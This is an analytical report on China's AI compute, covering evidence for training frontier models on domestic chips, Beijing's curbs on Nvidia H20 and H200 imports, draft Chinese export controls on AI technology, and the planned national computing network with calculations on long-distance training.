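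Alibaba had a reason to promote T-Head, since it had announced plans nine days earlier to list the subsidiary on the Hong Kong stock exchange. But a false statement to investors would carry legal risks, so Alibaba is probably doing some training on T-Head chips. Wu also forecast that Alibaba would do most of its training on T-Head chips in 2027 and 2028, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支*. This suggests that it was not yet doing so in 2026.

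There is less evidence about Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* reports that Z.ai kept the same base model for GLM-5.3 and attributed its gains mainly to post-training, so the release is not evidence of a new pre-training run on any chip. *SLAI T-Rex* cites the work behind the earlier GLM-5 as an example of post-training designed around Nvidia's CUDA or Google's TPU chips. That suggests foreign hardware, but a passing citation by another team is not conclusive.

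Companies have also used Chinese chips for smaller training runs. According to Hugging Face, the financial technology company Ant Group trained its Ling model on a mixture of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips, and Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips to continue pre-training a model. Baidu's run was about a tenth the size of Meituan's cluster.

### Nvidia's remaining role and the shortage of chips

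The *Journal* reported in November that China's top AI laboratories still relied on Nvidia to build their flagship models, especially in the early, most intensive stage of training. Many did so in data centers abroad. The reports about V5 and Meituan's claim could both still be true, because DeepSeek has not released V5 and LongCat is not among the country's leading models. A few months earlier, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham had also concluded that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, appeared to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

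These companies are short of computing power of every kind. People familiar with the matter said DeepSeek began placing limits on its chatbot in mid-November, including on the length of documents it would read, to move capacity to training. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing Kimi K3 in July, and in October it apologized for limiting use after another release. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the *Journal* that the shortage had contributed to repeated research delays over the past year.

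A company that turns away paying customers presumably can't rent enough suitable chips, domestic or foreign, at a price that makes serving them worthwhile. Usage limits alone are weaker evidence of a shortage because they could simply mean that a new model is popular, which may explain much of Moonshot's trouble. The engineers' accounts also suggest a shortage. Wu expects 2027 and 2028 to be perhaps the tightest years for computing power in China, although he also says that domestic supply "is developing faster than we expected," according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

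A single frontier project would take a large share of Huawei's output. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that developing a model like Kimi K3 would require 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. That equals 16 to 31 percent of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Scarcity also makes it harder to tell why a developer trains on domestic chips, since it may have had no alternative. The first reports of DeepSeek's plans for V5 appeared before Washington's November restriction on foreign data centers, so they are somewhat better evidence of preference than any switch announced afterward. Still, DeepSeek already faced limits on importing Nvidia's best chips and may have expected further limits.

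### What would confirm a frontier run on domestic chips

A technical report on V5 or the next Qwen could settle much of this if it included:

- The maker, model and number of chips at each stage of training, and the share of the work done on foreign chips
- The number of active parameters and training tokens, and the start and end dates
- Utilization, the method of calculating it and the number formats used
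- Failures, restarts and the time lost to them
- The source of the initial weights and of any training data generated by other models
- The chips used for preliminary experiments

The first four items would let outsiders check the claim with the training-time formula. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 950DTs could pre-train a model like K3 in about 49 days and that about 81,000 could do it in 30 days. A claim of 30 days with 10,000 chips would therefore need an explanation, such as a much smaller model or a large contribution from Nvidia chips.

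The last two items matter because a run can depend on Nvidia indirectly. A developer could start from weights it had pre-trained on Nvidia chips, or generate training data with a model running on them. Leaving out experiments is an even larger omission, since the final run may account for a fifth or less of a project's total computing. A company could truthfully say that it trained its flagship model on Ascend chips after doing most of the project's computing on Nvidia chips.

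The report would also have to show that the run was at the frontier. Total parameter count is a poor guide because mixture-of-experts models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. By Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimates, K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train, more than twice as many as LongCat but only a quarter of the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order. Comparing both training compute and independent test results with those of current leading models would be more informative.

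Published Ascend kernels would also help, because other teams could measure their speed on the same chips. But even a complete report could not show whether a developer chose its chips freely. Outsiders can observe that only while the US and Chinese governments both allow sales of a competitive Nvidia chip.

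## Chinese government rules that steer buyers away from foreign chips

The US government has twice reopened the Chinese market to an Nvidia chip that Chinese companies wanted, the H20 in July 2025 and the much stronger H200 that December. Both times, the Chinese government discouraged or blocked most purchases. Such rules are evidence of the Chinese government's intentions, and they can change before market shares do, because they affect new orders, while market shares reflect chips ordered months earlier.

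### How Beijing influences purchases

Officials often begin with guidance, meaning private, unpublished instructions to companies. Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* reports that in August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wanted Alibaba, ByteDance and other large companies to explain why they had chosen the H20 over domestic chips. Outsiders usually learn of guidance from unnamed sources, and officials can reverse it without an announcement. Customs checks are easier to detect because they hold up chips at the border.

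In late 2025, Beijing also issued guidance that new data centers with state funding should use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide on the rest case by case. The two people who described the guidance to Reuters did not make clear whether it applied nationally or only in some provinces, though Thubron's headline calls it a ban. A national rule would have a wide reach because most Chinese data centers have received some state funding. MERICS reports that the government also subsidizes energy for data centers that use domestic chips, which consume more electricity for the same work.

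Approved-product lists mainly affect public buyers. Xinchuang is a long-running campaign to replace foreign technology in sensitive Chinese computer systems. It added AI processors to its approved list for the first time in December 2025, all from Huawei and Cambricon, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*. The government did not publish the list. TrendForce, relaying the *Financial Times*, reported that several agencies and state-owned companies had received it, their first formal written instruction on the subject.

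On May 26, 2026, two state evaluation centers published a separate list of nine "secure and reliable" AI chips from seven companies. The list includes Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910, T-Head's Zhenwu M530 and M890, and one chip each from Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* describes the certifications as a de facto catalog for government agencies and central state-owned companies.

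Cambricon was on the December list but not the May one. udn's *大陸9款國產AI晶片通過安全測評 寒武紀未在列* explains that companies apply voluntarily, so Cambricon's absence doesn't mean that its chips failed. The centers accept applications twice a year, aim to finish within 90 working days and issue results valid for three years.

Certification is also weak evidence that a chip is Chinese-made. The evaluation covers production and supply as well as design, but the list doesn't specify which version of the Ascend 910 was certified, and the 910C contained Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory. The list also doesn't bind private internet companies, which are among the largest buyers of AI chips.

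In December 2025, officials also considered a quota that would make companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). It is unclear whether they adopted it. The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* reports quotas elsewhere in the industry. Companies building chip factories must show that at least half of their equipment is Chinese, and the planned national computing network would require at least 80 percent local technology.

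### The H20 in 2025

On July 14, 2025, Nvidia announced that US officials had promised to license the H20 again after blocking it in April. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restrictions a "negotiating chip" in trade talks that also covered Chinese rare-earth minerals.

Chinese demand appeared strong at the time. Ferreira reports in *TSMC Secures 300,000 H20 AI Chip Order* that Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock and ordered wafers for another 300,000. Jensen Huang had said that restarting production would depend on the volume of orders.

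The US Commerce Department began issuing licenses in August. The Daily Star's *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China* reported that Chinese authorities had already raised concerns about security risks in the H20, and that Nvidia had denied its products contained "backdoors" for remote access or control. Chinese state media called the chip unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment. Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China* reported that the ministry then questioned companies about their purchases, and that Nvidia halted production in late August.

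Demand for the H20 fell after government pressure, with no sign that a better domestic chip had become available. But the H20's low arithmetic speed made it fairly easy for Beijing to refuse. Refusing the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's performance, would hurt Chinese developers much more.

### The H200 in 2025 and 2026

When President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, he said Xi Jinping had "responded positively", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump approves sale of advanced Nvidia AI chips to approved Chinese customers* (2025). Nvidia told Chinese clients it aimed to ship 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million, nearly three times Nvidia's inventory, at around $27,000 each.

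In January, the same week that Washington formally approved H200 sales to China, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. Officials also told customs agents not to let the chips in. One person briefed on the matter called this "basically a ban for now", according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. Officials were discussing exemptions for universities and research and development.

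The ban soon appeared to loosen. China agreed in January to import several hundred thousand H200s, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In March, Huang said Nvidia had licenses and purchase orders for many Chinese customers and was restarting production. dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reported that both governments had cleared the shipments, but Business Standard wrote that Beijing still had to approve the imports.

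Later events fit Business Standard's account better. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that by May 14, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. A person familiar with the matter said buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, partly because of an unspecified change on the American side.

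Incompatible Chinese and American requirements may also have contributed. Beijing had told companies to limit their use of Nvidia chips to operations abroad, while American regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips only in China, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

In July, US officials called the number of chips shipped "trivial", according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also reports negligible deliveries, even though Washington had licensed more buyers.

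That month, Chinese officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training. According to CNA, officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that the chips had to remain in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them. By November, when Nvidia said it had stopped its licensed shipments, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were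 in storage in Hong Kong.

### What the figure of nearly 900,000 chips means

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released export license records on November 19, 2026. As of May 11, Washington had approved 879,868 chips for China across 21 license applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). The total includes AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200. Tencent and a subsidiary, for example, could buy 75,000 chips from each company.

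The figure counts approvals rather than deliveries. According to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, the records mark the orders he lists, including those for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, as "not shipped". The records also omit any licenses Washington granted after May 11.

| Stage | Number of chips | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from Chinese companies | More than 2 million H200s | January 2026 | Asia Financial |
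| Requests for US licenses | 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips | December 2025–May 2026 | Mathur |
| US approvals | 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips | By May 11, 2026 | Freedom Bunker |
| Possible total of Chinese approvals | Fewer than 200,000 H200s | July 2026 | CNA |
| Reported deliveries | About 10,000 H200s each for several companies | By November 2026 | CNA |

The orders and license requests probably overstate demand. Companies that expect rationing may order more than they need, and several sellers may have sought licenses to supply the same customer. Nvidia's applications also named two companies that the committee's chairman describes as fronts for smuggling. But even if real demand was only half of the January orders, or 1 million chips, Beijing's reported limit would cover less than a fifth of it.

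American licensing caused some of the early delays. Business Standard cites prolonged national security reviews in Washington as one reason Nvidia had paused production before March. But those reviews cannot explain why chips that had already reached Hong Kong stayed there. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* also reports that the U.S. official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

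Companies still appeared to want the H200, judging by prices. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to one person cited by CNA. That is about $112,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, compared with $27,000 for a chip alone in January.

The Business Times reported that in a June Bloomberg Intelligence survey, Chinese technology executives expected 46 percent of their AI accelerator spending over the next 12 months to go to local chips, up from 30 percent at the time. They still expected to spend slightly more than half on other chips, so the H200 episode is strong evidence that Beijing was willing to refuse American chips, but not that Chinese companies were.

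### Why Beijing might refuse the chips

One explanation is a settled policy of self-reliance. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on US-China relations, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Chinese leaders believe they cannot depend on "the democratic world's technologies", according to Hindustan Times. The rules on factory equipment support this view, since Beijing eventually wants all of the equipment to be Chinese. He Hui of the research firm Omdia told ABC News that China now believes it can supply chips itself.

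Exceptions for training are compatible with self-reliance if they are temporary. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that officials see American chips as a stopgap while domestic manufacturers catch up. If large imports continued after Chinese companies could make comparable chips, they would be hard to explain as a stopgap.

Beijing may also have been bargaining. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group said in January that Beijing was "pushing to see what bigger concessions they can get" on technology controls before a planned visit by Trump. Trump and Xi met in May, but Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports in November, so either the concessions were too small or bargaining was not the main reason.

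Chinese officials have also cited security. The US government routes H200s through American territory to collect its 25 percent fee, and Beijing worries that the chips could have hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget. The concern is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain why officials would let leading AI companies train models on the same chips. Officials might consider inference riskier because it handles users' data and keeps services running every day.

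Protection of local chipmakers explains the distinction between training and inference more directly. Domestic chips compete best in inference, so reserving that market for them gives Chinese chip designers customers without depriving AI developers of Nvidia chips for training. The proposal to bundle H200s with domestic chips would have served the same purpose. Demand for domestic chips already exceeds supply, however, so their makers hardly need protection to sell what they produce now. They may still benefit from being assured that customers won't return to Nvidia after new factories open and developers have adapted their software.

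These motives can coexist, and different parts of the government may have different ones. A mixture of self-reliance and protection fits the evidence best, because it explains both the small allowances for training and the refusal to open the market after the May summit. The table shows how each motive, on its own, would probably affect Beijing's response to three possible changes.

| Main motive | Washington relaxes other technology controls | Domestic chips match Nvidia's | Inspectors establish that the chips are safe |
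|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | Refusal continues | Refusal continues and exemptions end | Refusal continues |
| Bargaining | Imports rise soon afterward | Beijing can demand more because it needs the chips less | Little change |
| Security | Little change | Refusal continues for sensitive uses | Imports rise |
| Protection of local chipmakers | Little change | Restrictions may ease | Little change |

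Exemptions offer a more immediate test of what companies prefer. At least two, ByteDance and Tencent, took H200s when case-by-case permits allowed it. Outsiders would learn much more from a record of which companies applied, how many chips they requested and what Beijing approved. If applications fell as new domestic chips appeared, and companies left part of their allowances unused, their own preferences would probably have shifted toward domestic chips.

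The terms of the exemptions could also indicate the government's motive. Requiring exempt buyers to purchase Huawei chips as well would suggest that it wants to protect domestic chipmakers, while requiring them to keep Nvidia chips away from government data would suggest a security concern. A fixed date for replacing the Nvidia chips would fit a goal of self-reliance. If approvals clustered around trade negotiations, that would fit the use of exemptions for bargaining.

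Beijing's treatment of the RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered could provide another test, because these cards probably compete more directly with domestic inference chips than the H200 does. If Beijing let most of the cards in, neither self-reliance nor protection would explain its treatment of the H200 very well.

Beijing reportedly blocked the H200 and agreed to import it in the same month, so a single report of a ban or an approval is weak evidence of whether China is steering buyers away from foreign chips. Instructions are more informative when they are in writing, apply to many buyers and stay in force after a diplomatic meeting. Observers can then compare them with customs data and deliveries.

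### Restrictions on exporting Chinese AI technology

The rules on foreign chips concern China's dependence on the United States, but Beijing has also proposed export controls that could limit American access to Chinese AI. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports. Beijing would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and require licenses for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

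The prohibited group includes models trained on China's "core data" and AI agents for highly sensitive uses such as national defense, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A license would be necessary for the core technology of a model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three criteria:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
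- The model meets the draft's standard for world-leading capability.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 would qualify by parameter count, although its pre-training used only an estimated quarter or so of the operations the first criterion requires. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, certain chip designs would also need a license, including designs for AI chips that stack dies or place them side by side on an interposer.

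The prohibitions and license requirements are still proposals, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to foreign users or transfer control of its owner to a foreign entity. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* found no earlier revision of the catalog that introduced such a system alongside a draft, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

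The draft might have little effect on open-weight models, the Chinese AI technology most widely used abroad. It excludes technology already in the public domain, and exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licenses, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export, but a Chinese company using its own servers there could also get an automatic license.

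Analysts disagree about the motive here too. The commerce ministry cites concerns about misuse and human control of AI and says the rules target no particular country. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reported that Lian Jye Su of Omdia told the Associated Press the rules could be a response to Western demands for sovereignty over key technologies. Beijing has used the catalog as leverage before. In 2020, it added algorithms to the catalog after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets.

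Future model releases would show how strictly Beijing applies the controls. If Chinese companies kept publishing the weights of models above 2 trillion parameters, American developers could continue to use them. If the companies began withholding those weights while still publishing smaller models, the licensing threshold would be a likely reason, though they might also want to earn more from their best models.

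## The plan for a national computing network

The Chinese government is also trying to influence where companies install their chips and who can use them. Its planned national computing network could give domestic chipmakers a large protected market. A single national AI project would take much more than connecting data centers, though the network could look like preparation for one.

### Three kinds of consolidation

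"Consolidation" can refer to three changes. Co-location puts many chips at one site, close enough together to form a compute cluster. Pooling leaves the chips where they are and uses a shared scheduler to send work to whichever site has spare capacity. Central allocation lets one authority decide which companies and projects get computing power.

Each case would look different from the outside. Co-location requires very large buildings with their own substations and allows training runs on tens of thousands of chips in one place. Under pooling, a customer in Shanghai could submit a job without choosing a data center, and the job might run in Gansu. Remote sites would become busier, and prices for similar chips in different regions would move closer together. Under central allocation, some companies would have to give up capacity they owned or had ordered, and favored projects would receive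 chips ahead of customers willing to pay more.

A government can do any one of these without the others. It could ration chips through purchase permits, for example, without connecting any data centers. Monitoring gives a government less control than any of the three, since officials can know how many chips a data center has without being able to run anything on them.

### From East Data, West Computing to the 2026 plans

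China planned the network because demand for computing is concentrated in the east, while the west has more land and cheap wind and solar power. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) traces the resulting program, "East Data, West Computing," from a 2020 proposal at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, to its launch in February 2022.

The program has eight hubs, which are whole regions, and ten data center clusters, which are smaller areas within them. Four hubs are near major centers of demand: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the area around Guangdong and Hong Kong, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia.

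Some of the western clusters grew from almost nothing. Qingyang, in Gansu, had no large server halls in 2021. By the end of 2025 it had more than 110,000 PFLOPS of computing power, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). A PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second, and 1,000 PFLOPS make one EFLOPS.

In October 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other bodies set national targets in the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). They aimed for 300 EFLOPS of computing power of all kinds by 2025 and faster connections between hubs. They were much less definite about pooling computing power, which they told "all parties" to explore.

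The 2025 plans were mostly about making the connections work. MIIT's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025) offered support to companies and institutes that could develop 22 technologies by 2026, including faster links within and between computing centers. The National Data Administration, which coordinates the network, expected pilot tests by 2026, coverage of large and medium-sized cities by 2028 and a largely complete system by 2029, according to Hanso.

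The network became a higher priority in 2026. The Five-Year Plan released in March called for building it. In April, a "top-level decision" placed it among six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and electricity, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

The best-known details come from Bloomberg's June 9 report, *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. It cited unnamed people who said Beijing was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years, mainly from government bonds and state funds. State-owned China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centers, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology. The sources said the discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

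Official announcements since then support only parts of this account. On July 31 the NDRC said it expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). This may be compatible with Bloomberg's figure, which leaves out spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, because the NDRC said the investment would come mainly from enterprises. But the NDRC's figure is a projection rather than a budget, and in late August the agency was still working out how to finance the six networks, according to Caixin's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026).

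In September, MIIT published a plan that includes 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by 2030 and a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing, according to EHangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). Information infrastructure should be a broader category than computing networks, yet MIIT's figure is smaller than the NDRC's. The two agencies are probably counting different things, so adding their figures would be a mistake.

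| Plan or statement | Date | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT action plan | October 2023 | 300 EFLOPS by 2025; explore shared scheduling | Adopted |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | Build the national network | Adopted |
| Bloomberg report | June 2026 | 2 trillion yuan; at least 80 percent Chinese technology | Unnamed sources describing early discussions |
| NDRC statement | July 2026 | 4 trillion yuan of direct investment | Official projection |
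| MIIT sector plan | September 2026 | 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030 | Adopted |

The passage of MIIT's September plan that HK01 describes calls for more work to adapt data centers to domestic chips but gives no percentage, so the 80 percent requirement still rests on Bloomberg's sources.

Even if Beijing adopts the requirement, its effect will depend on what the percentage covers. Quartz, summarizing the Bloomberg report, says the percentage covers both hardware and software. Suppose AI chips make up 60 percent of a data center's technology spending and everything else is Chinese. If the rule applied only to the total, the operator could still spend a third of its chip budget on Nvidia.

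The supply of domestic chips could limit the network more than the rule does. If half of the 2 trillion yuan went to AI chips and 80 percent of those were domestic, the network would buy about $24 billion of Chinese chips a year. That is twice the revenue Huawei expects from AI chips in 2026, and private companies are competing for the same chips.

### What the official capacity figures measure

China had 2,592 EFLOPS of AI computing at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, according to MIIT figures in IT之家's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座，千兆光网 10G PON 端口达 3340 万个* (2026). This total does not give a sound estimate of China's capacity in H100-equivalents, although dividing it by the roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations an H100 performs each second gives 2.6 million.

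MIIT's 2023 plan set a target of 300 EFLOPS, with 35 percent, or 105 EFLOPS, for AI computing. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群* (2026) gives the official AI total for the end of 2025 as 1,590 EFLOPS, about 15 times the target. Much of the difference may come from a change in number format. Hanso gives the 300 EFLOPS target in 32-bit operations, while officials now report AI computing in 16-bit operations. An H100 is rated at 67 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and nearly 15 times that in 16-bit arithmetic, though the ratio is smaller for some other chips.

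The total also grew unevenly. The official growth rate implies about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025, so the total rose by about half in the last three months of that year, then by less than a fifth in the next quarter. Few if any H20s were on sale in late 2025, so companies may have installed many domestic or stored chips, but officials may also have begun counting existing sites.

The total has the usual weaknesses of on-paper speed, and it includes idle chips. Some sites may also report the speed Nvidia advertises for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the numbers and double the rating. By the official figures, capacity grew by the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s in the year to September 2026. That is at the upper end of the 1.2 million to 1.6 million in the earlier example of China's 2025 chip purchases, so the official figures could be roughly the right size. But they do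 not separate foreign chips from domestic ones, so they are of little use for measuring substitution.

### Monitored, pooled and allocated

In June 2026 a test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen was monitoring 1.37 million PFLOPS, about 72 percent of China's total AI computing capacity, according to People's Daily. By late August it covered 1.45 million PFLOPS, and more than 20 organizations that schedule computing had joined, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). But the national total had already reached 2.185 million PFLOPS in June, so the monitored share had probably fallen to about two-thirds.

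MIIT has its own platform, which connects to systems in all 31 provincial-level regions and includes a marketplace with more than 10,000 business users. In September, Xinhua carried an article about the platform that lists integrated scheduling among the next steps. A separate national "compute internet" platform had gathered 362 EFLOPS by the end of September, according to udn, or 14 percent of the national total. Even that figure may include capacity that operators have registered but do not offer to outside customers.

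Monitoring is widespread and pooling has begun, but there is little sign of central allocation. Zhang Huawei, who manages a scheduling platform at China Mobile, told People's Daily that it was still an open question "whether a unified scheduling authority is needed". Several state bodies also run overlapping platforms, which would be unlikely if a single authority were already assigning computing power.

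Official figures also make co-location look more advanced than it is. People's Daily reports that the eight hubs contained more than 80 percent of national AI capacity in March. But the hubs are large regions, spread from Inner Mongolia to Guangdong, and they include most of China's largest cities. A training run depends on how many chips are at one site, which the hub totals do not show.

### Training across long distances

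Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a signal needs at least 10 milliseconds to cover 2,000 kilometers. Real cables do not run straight, and the 2023 plan allowed delays between hub clusters of up to 1.5 times the theoretical minimum. Someone using a chatbot would not notice an extra 10 or 15 milliseconds, but the delay would make some methods of training impractical.

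Suppose a developer split every layer of a 100-layer model between two sites 2,000 kilometers apart, and each layer required four exchanges of data. The 400 exchanges would add 4 seconds of waiting to each batch of training data. If each exchange took 10 microseconds inside one data center, the wait would be 4 milliseconds.

A better method gives each site a complete copy of the model and a different portion of the data. After each training step, the sites combine their gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change. A model with a trillion weights has 2 terabytes (TB) of gradients if each takes two bytes. The time needed to send them depends on the speed of the connection:

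Transfer time = 8 × bytes ÷ bits per second

- At 100 gigabits a second (Gb/s): 8 × 2 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹¹ = 160 seconds
- At 10 terabits a second (Tb/s): 8 × 2 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹³ = 1.6 seconds

Bandwidth is a much larger problem than distance, which adds only about a hundredth of a second. The calculation assumes that two sites send their gradients at the same time. With many sites, a common method of combining gradients would require each site to send almost twice as much data.

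Developers can reduce the traffic by synchronizing less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then combine the accumulated changes. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers tested one such method, DiLoCo, with eight groups of chips that synchronized every 500 steps. The resulting models were about as good as those from ordinary training, but they had at most 400 million weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's.

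If the sites stop working during each exchange, the share of time they spend training is:

Efficiency = H × t ÷ (H × t + transfer time)

H is the number of steps between exchanges and t is the length of a step. The table uses 2 TB and a step of 16 seconds.

| Steps between exchanges | Efficiency at 100 Gb/s | Efficiency at 10 Tb/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 91% |
| 10 | 50% | 99% |
| 100 | 91% | More than 99% |
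| 500 | 98% | More than 99% |

These percentages measure how busy the chips are, not how much the model learns. The model's copies diverge between exchanges, so a run might need more steps to reach the same quality. The sites also have to keep pace with one another, which is harder if they use different chips.

Every site must also be able to hold and train the whole model, so infrequent synchronization could connect several large clusters but would not turn hundreds of small, half-empty data centers into one large cluster.

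Long-distance links are better suited to inference, because copies of a model do not need to communicate with each other. The links can also support reinforcement learning, with distant sites generating answers while a central cluster updates the weights. At 100 Gb/s, sending 2 TB of new weights takes less than three minutes.

### The claim of 98 percent efficiency

In December 2025, China opened an experimental network that connects 40 cities with 55,000 kilometers of optical lines. Its director, Liu Yunjie, said that computing centers linked by the network were 98 percent as efficient as a single center, according to Gizmodo's *China launches 34,175-mile AI network that acts like one massive supercomputer* (2025). *China Activates Nationwide AI Network Linking 40 Cities at Near Single-Center Efficiency*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that each training step for very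 large models took about 16 seconds.

At 98 percent efficiency, a 16-second step leaves about a third of a second for waiting. The network's best-documented test was much too slow to send a large model's gradients in that time. China Daily reports that the network carried 72 TB of telescope data from Guizhou to Hubei in 1.6 hours, an average of 100 Gb/s. At that speed, it could move about 4 gigabytes in a third of a second. Even if the transfer continued throughout the 16-second step while the chips kept working, it could move only 200 gigabytes, a tenth of the gradients for a trillion-weight model.

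The claim could still be true if the training test used a smaller model or a much faster connection than the telescope test, or if the sites synchronized rarely. As the table shows, a 100 Gb/s link would give exactly this efficiency with one exchange every 500 steps, though the match may be a coincidence.

To evaluate the claim, outsiders would need to know how large the model was, how fast the links were, how often the sites exchanged data, and how the finished model compared with one trained at a single site. Tom's Hardware's *China switches on CENI research network with 72TB transfer test across 1000km* describes the system as an experimental research network. The system's results do not show that ordinary data centers in the national network can train a model together.

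### Why Beijing wants the network

The Chinese government may want to get more computing out of the chips it already has. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that US export controls pushed Beijing toward this. More government support can do little to speed up chip research, she writes, but the state can improve how data centers are organized. She also says local governments rushed to build data centers without enough regard for demand or power supply.

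Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding that only 34 to 41 percent of rack space was in use in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. This is evidence of waste, but not necessarily of idle chips, because empty racks contain no chips for a scheduler to run jobs on. Some installed chips are probably idle too. But if many of them were suitable for large models, DeepSeek and Moonshot would presumably have rented them instead of limiting their own customers. The same association found that incompatible hardware and software prevented western centers from running some eastern customers' jobs. Common standards may therefore raise utilization more than faster cables would.

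So much of the construction is in the west because electricity is cheap there. Computing centers in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. If a chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt all year, moving it west saves about 4,000 yuan, or $580, which is modest compared with the chip's price of more than $20,000.

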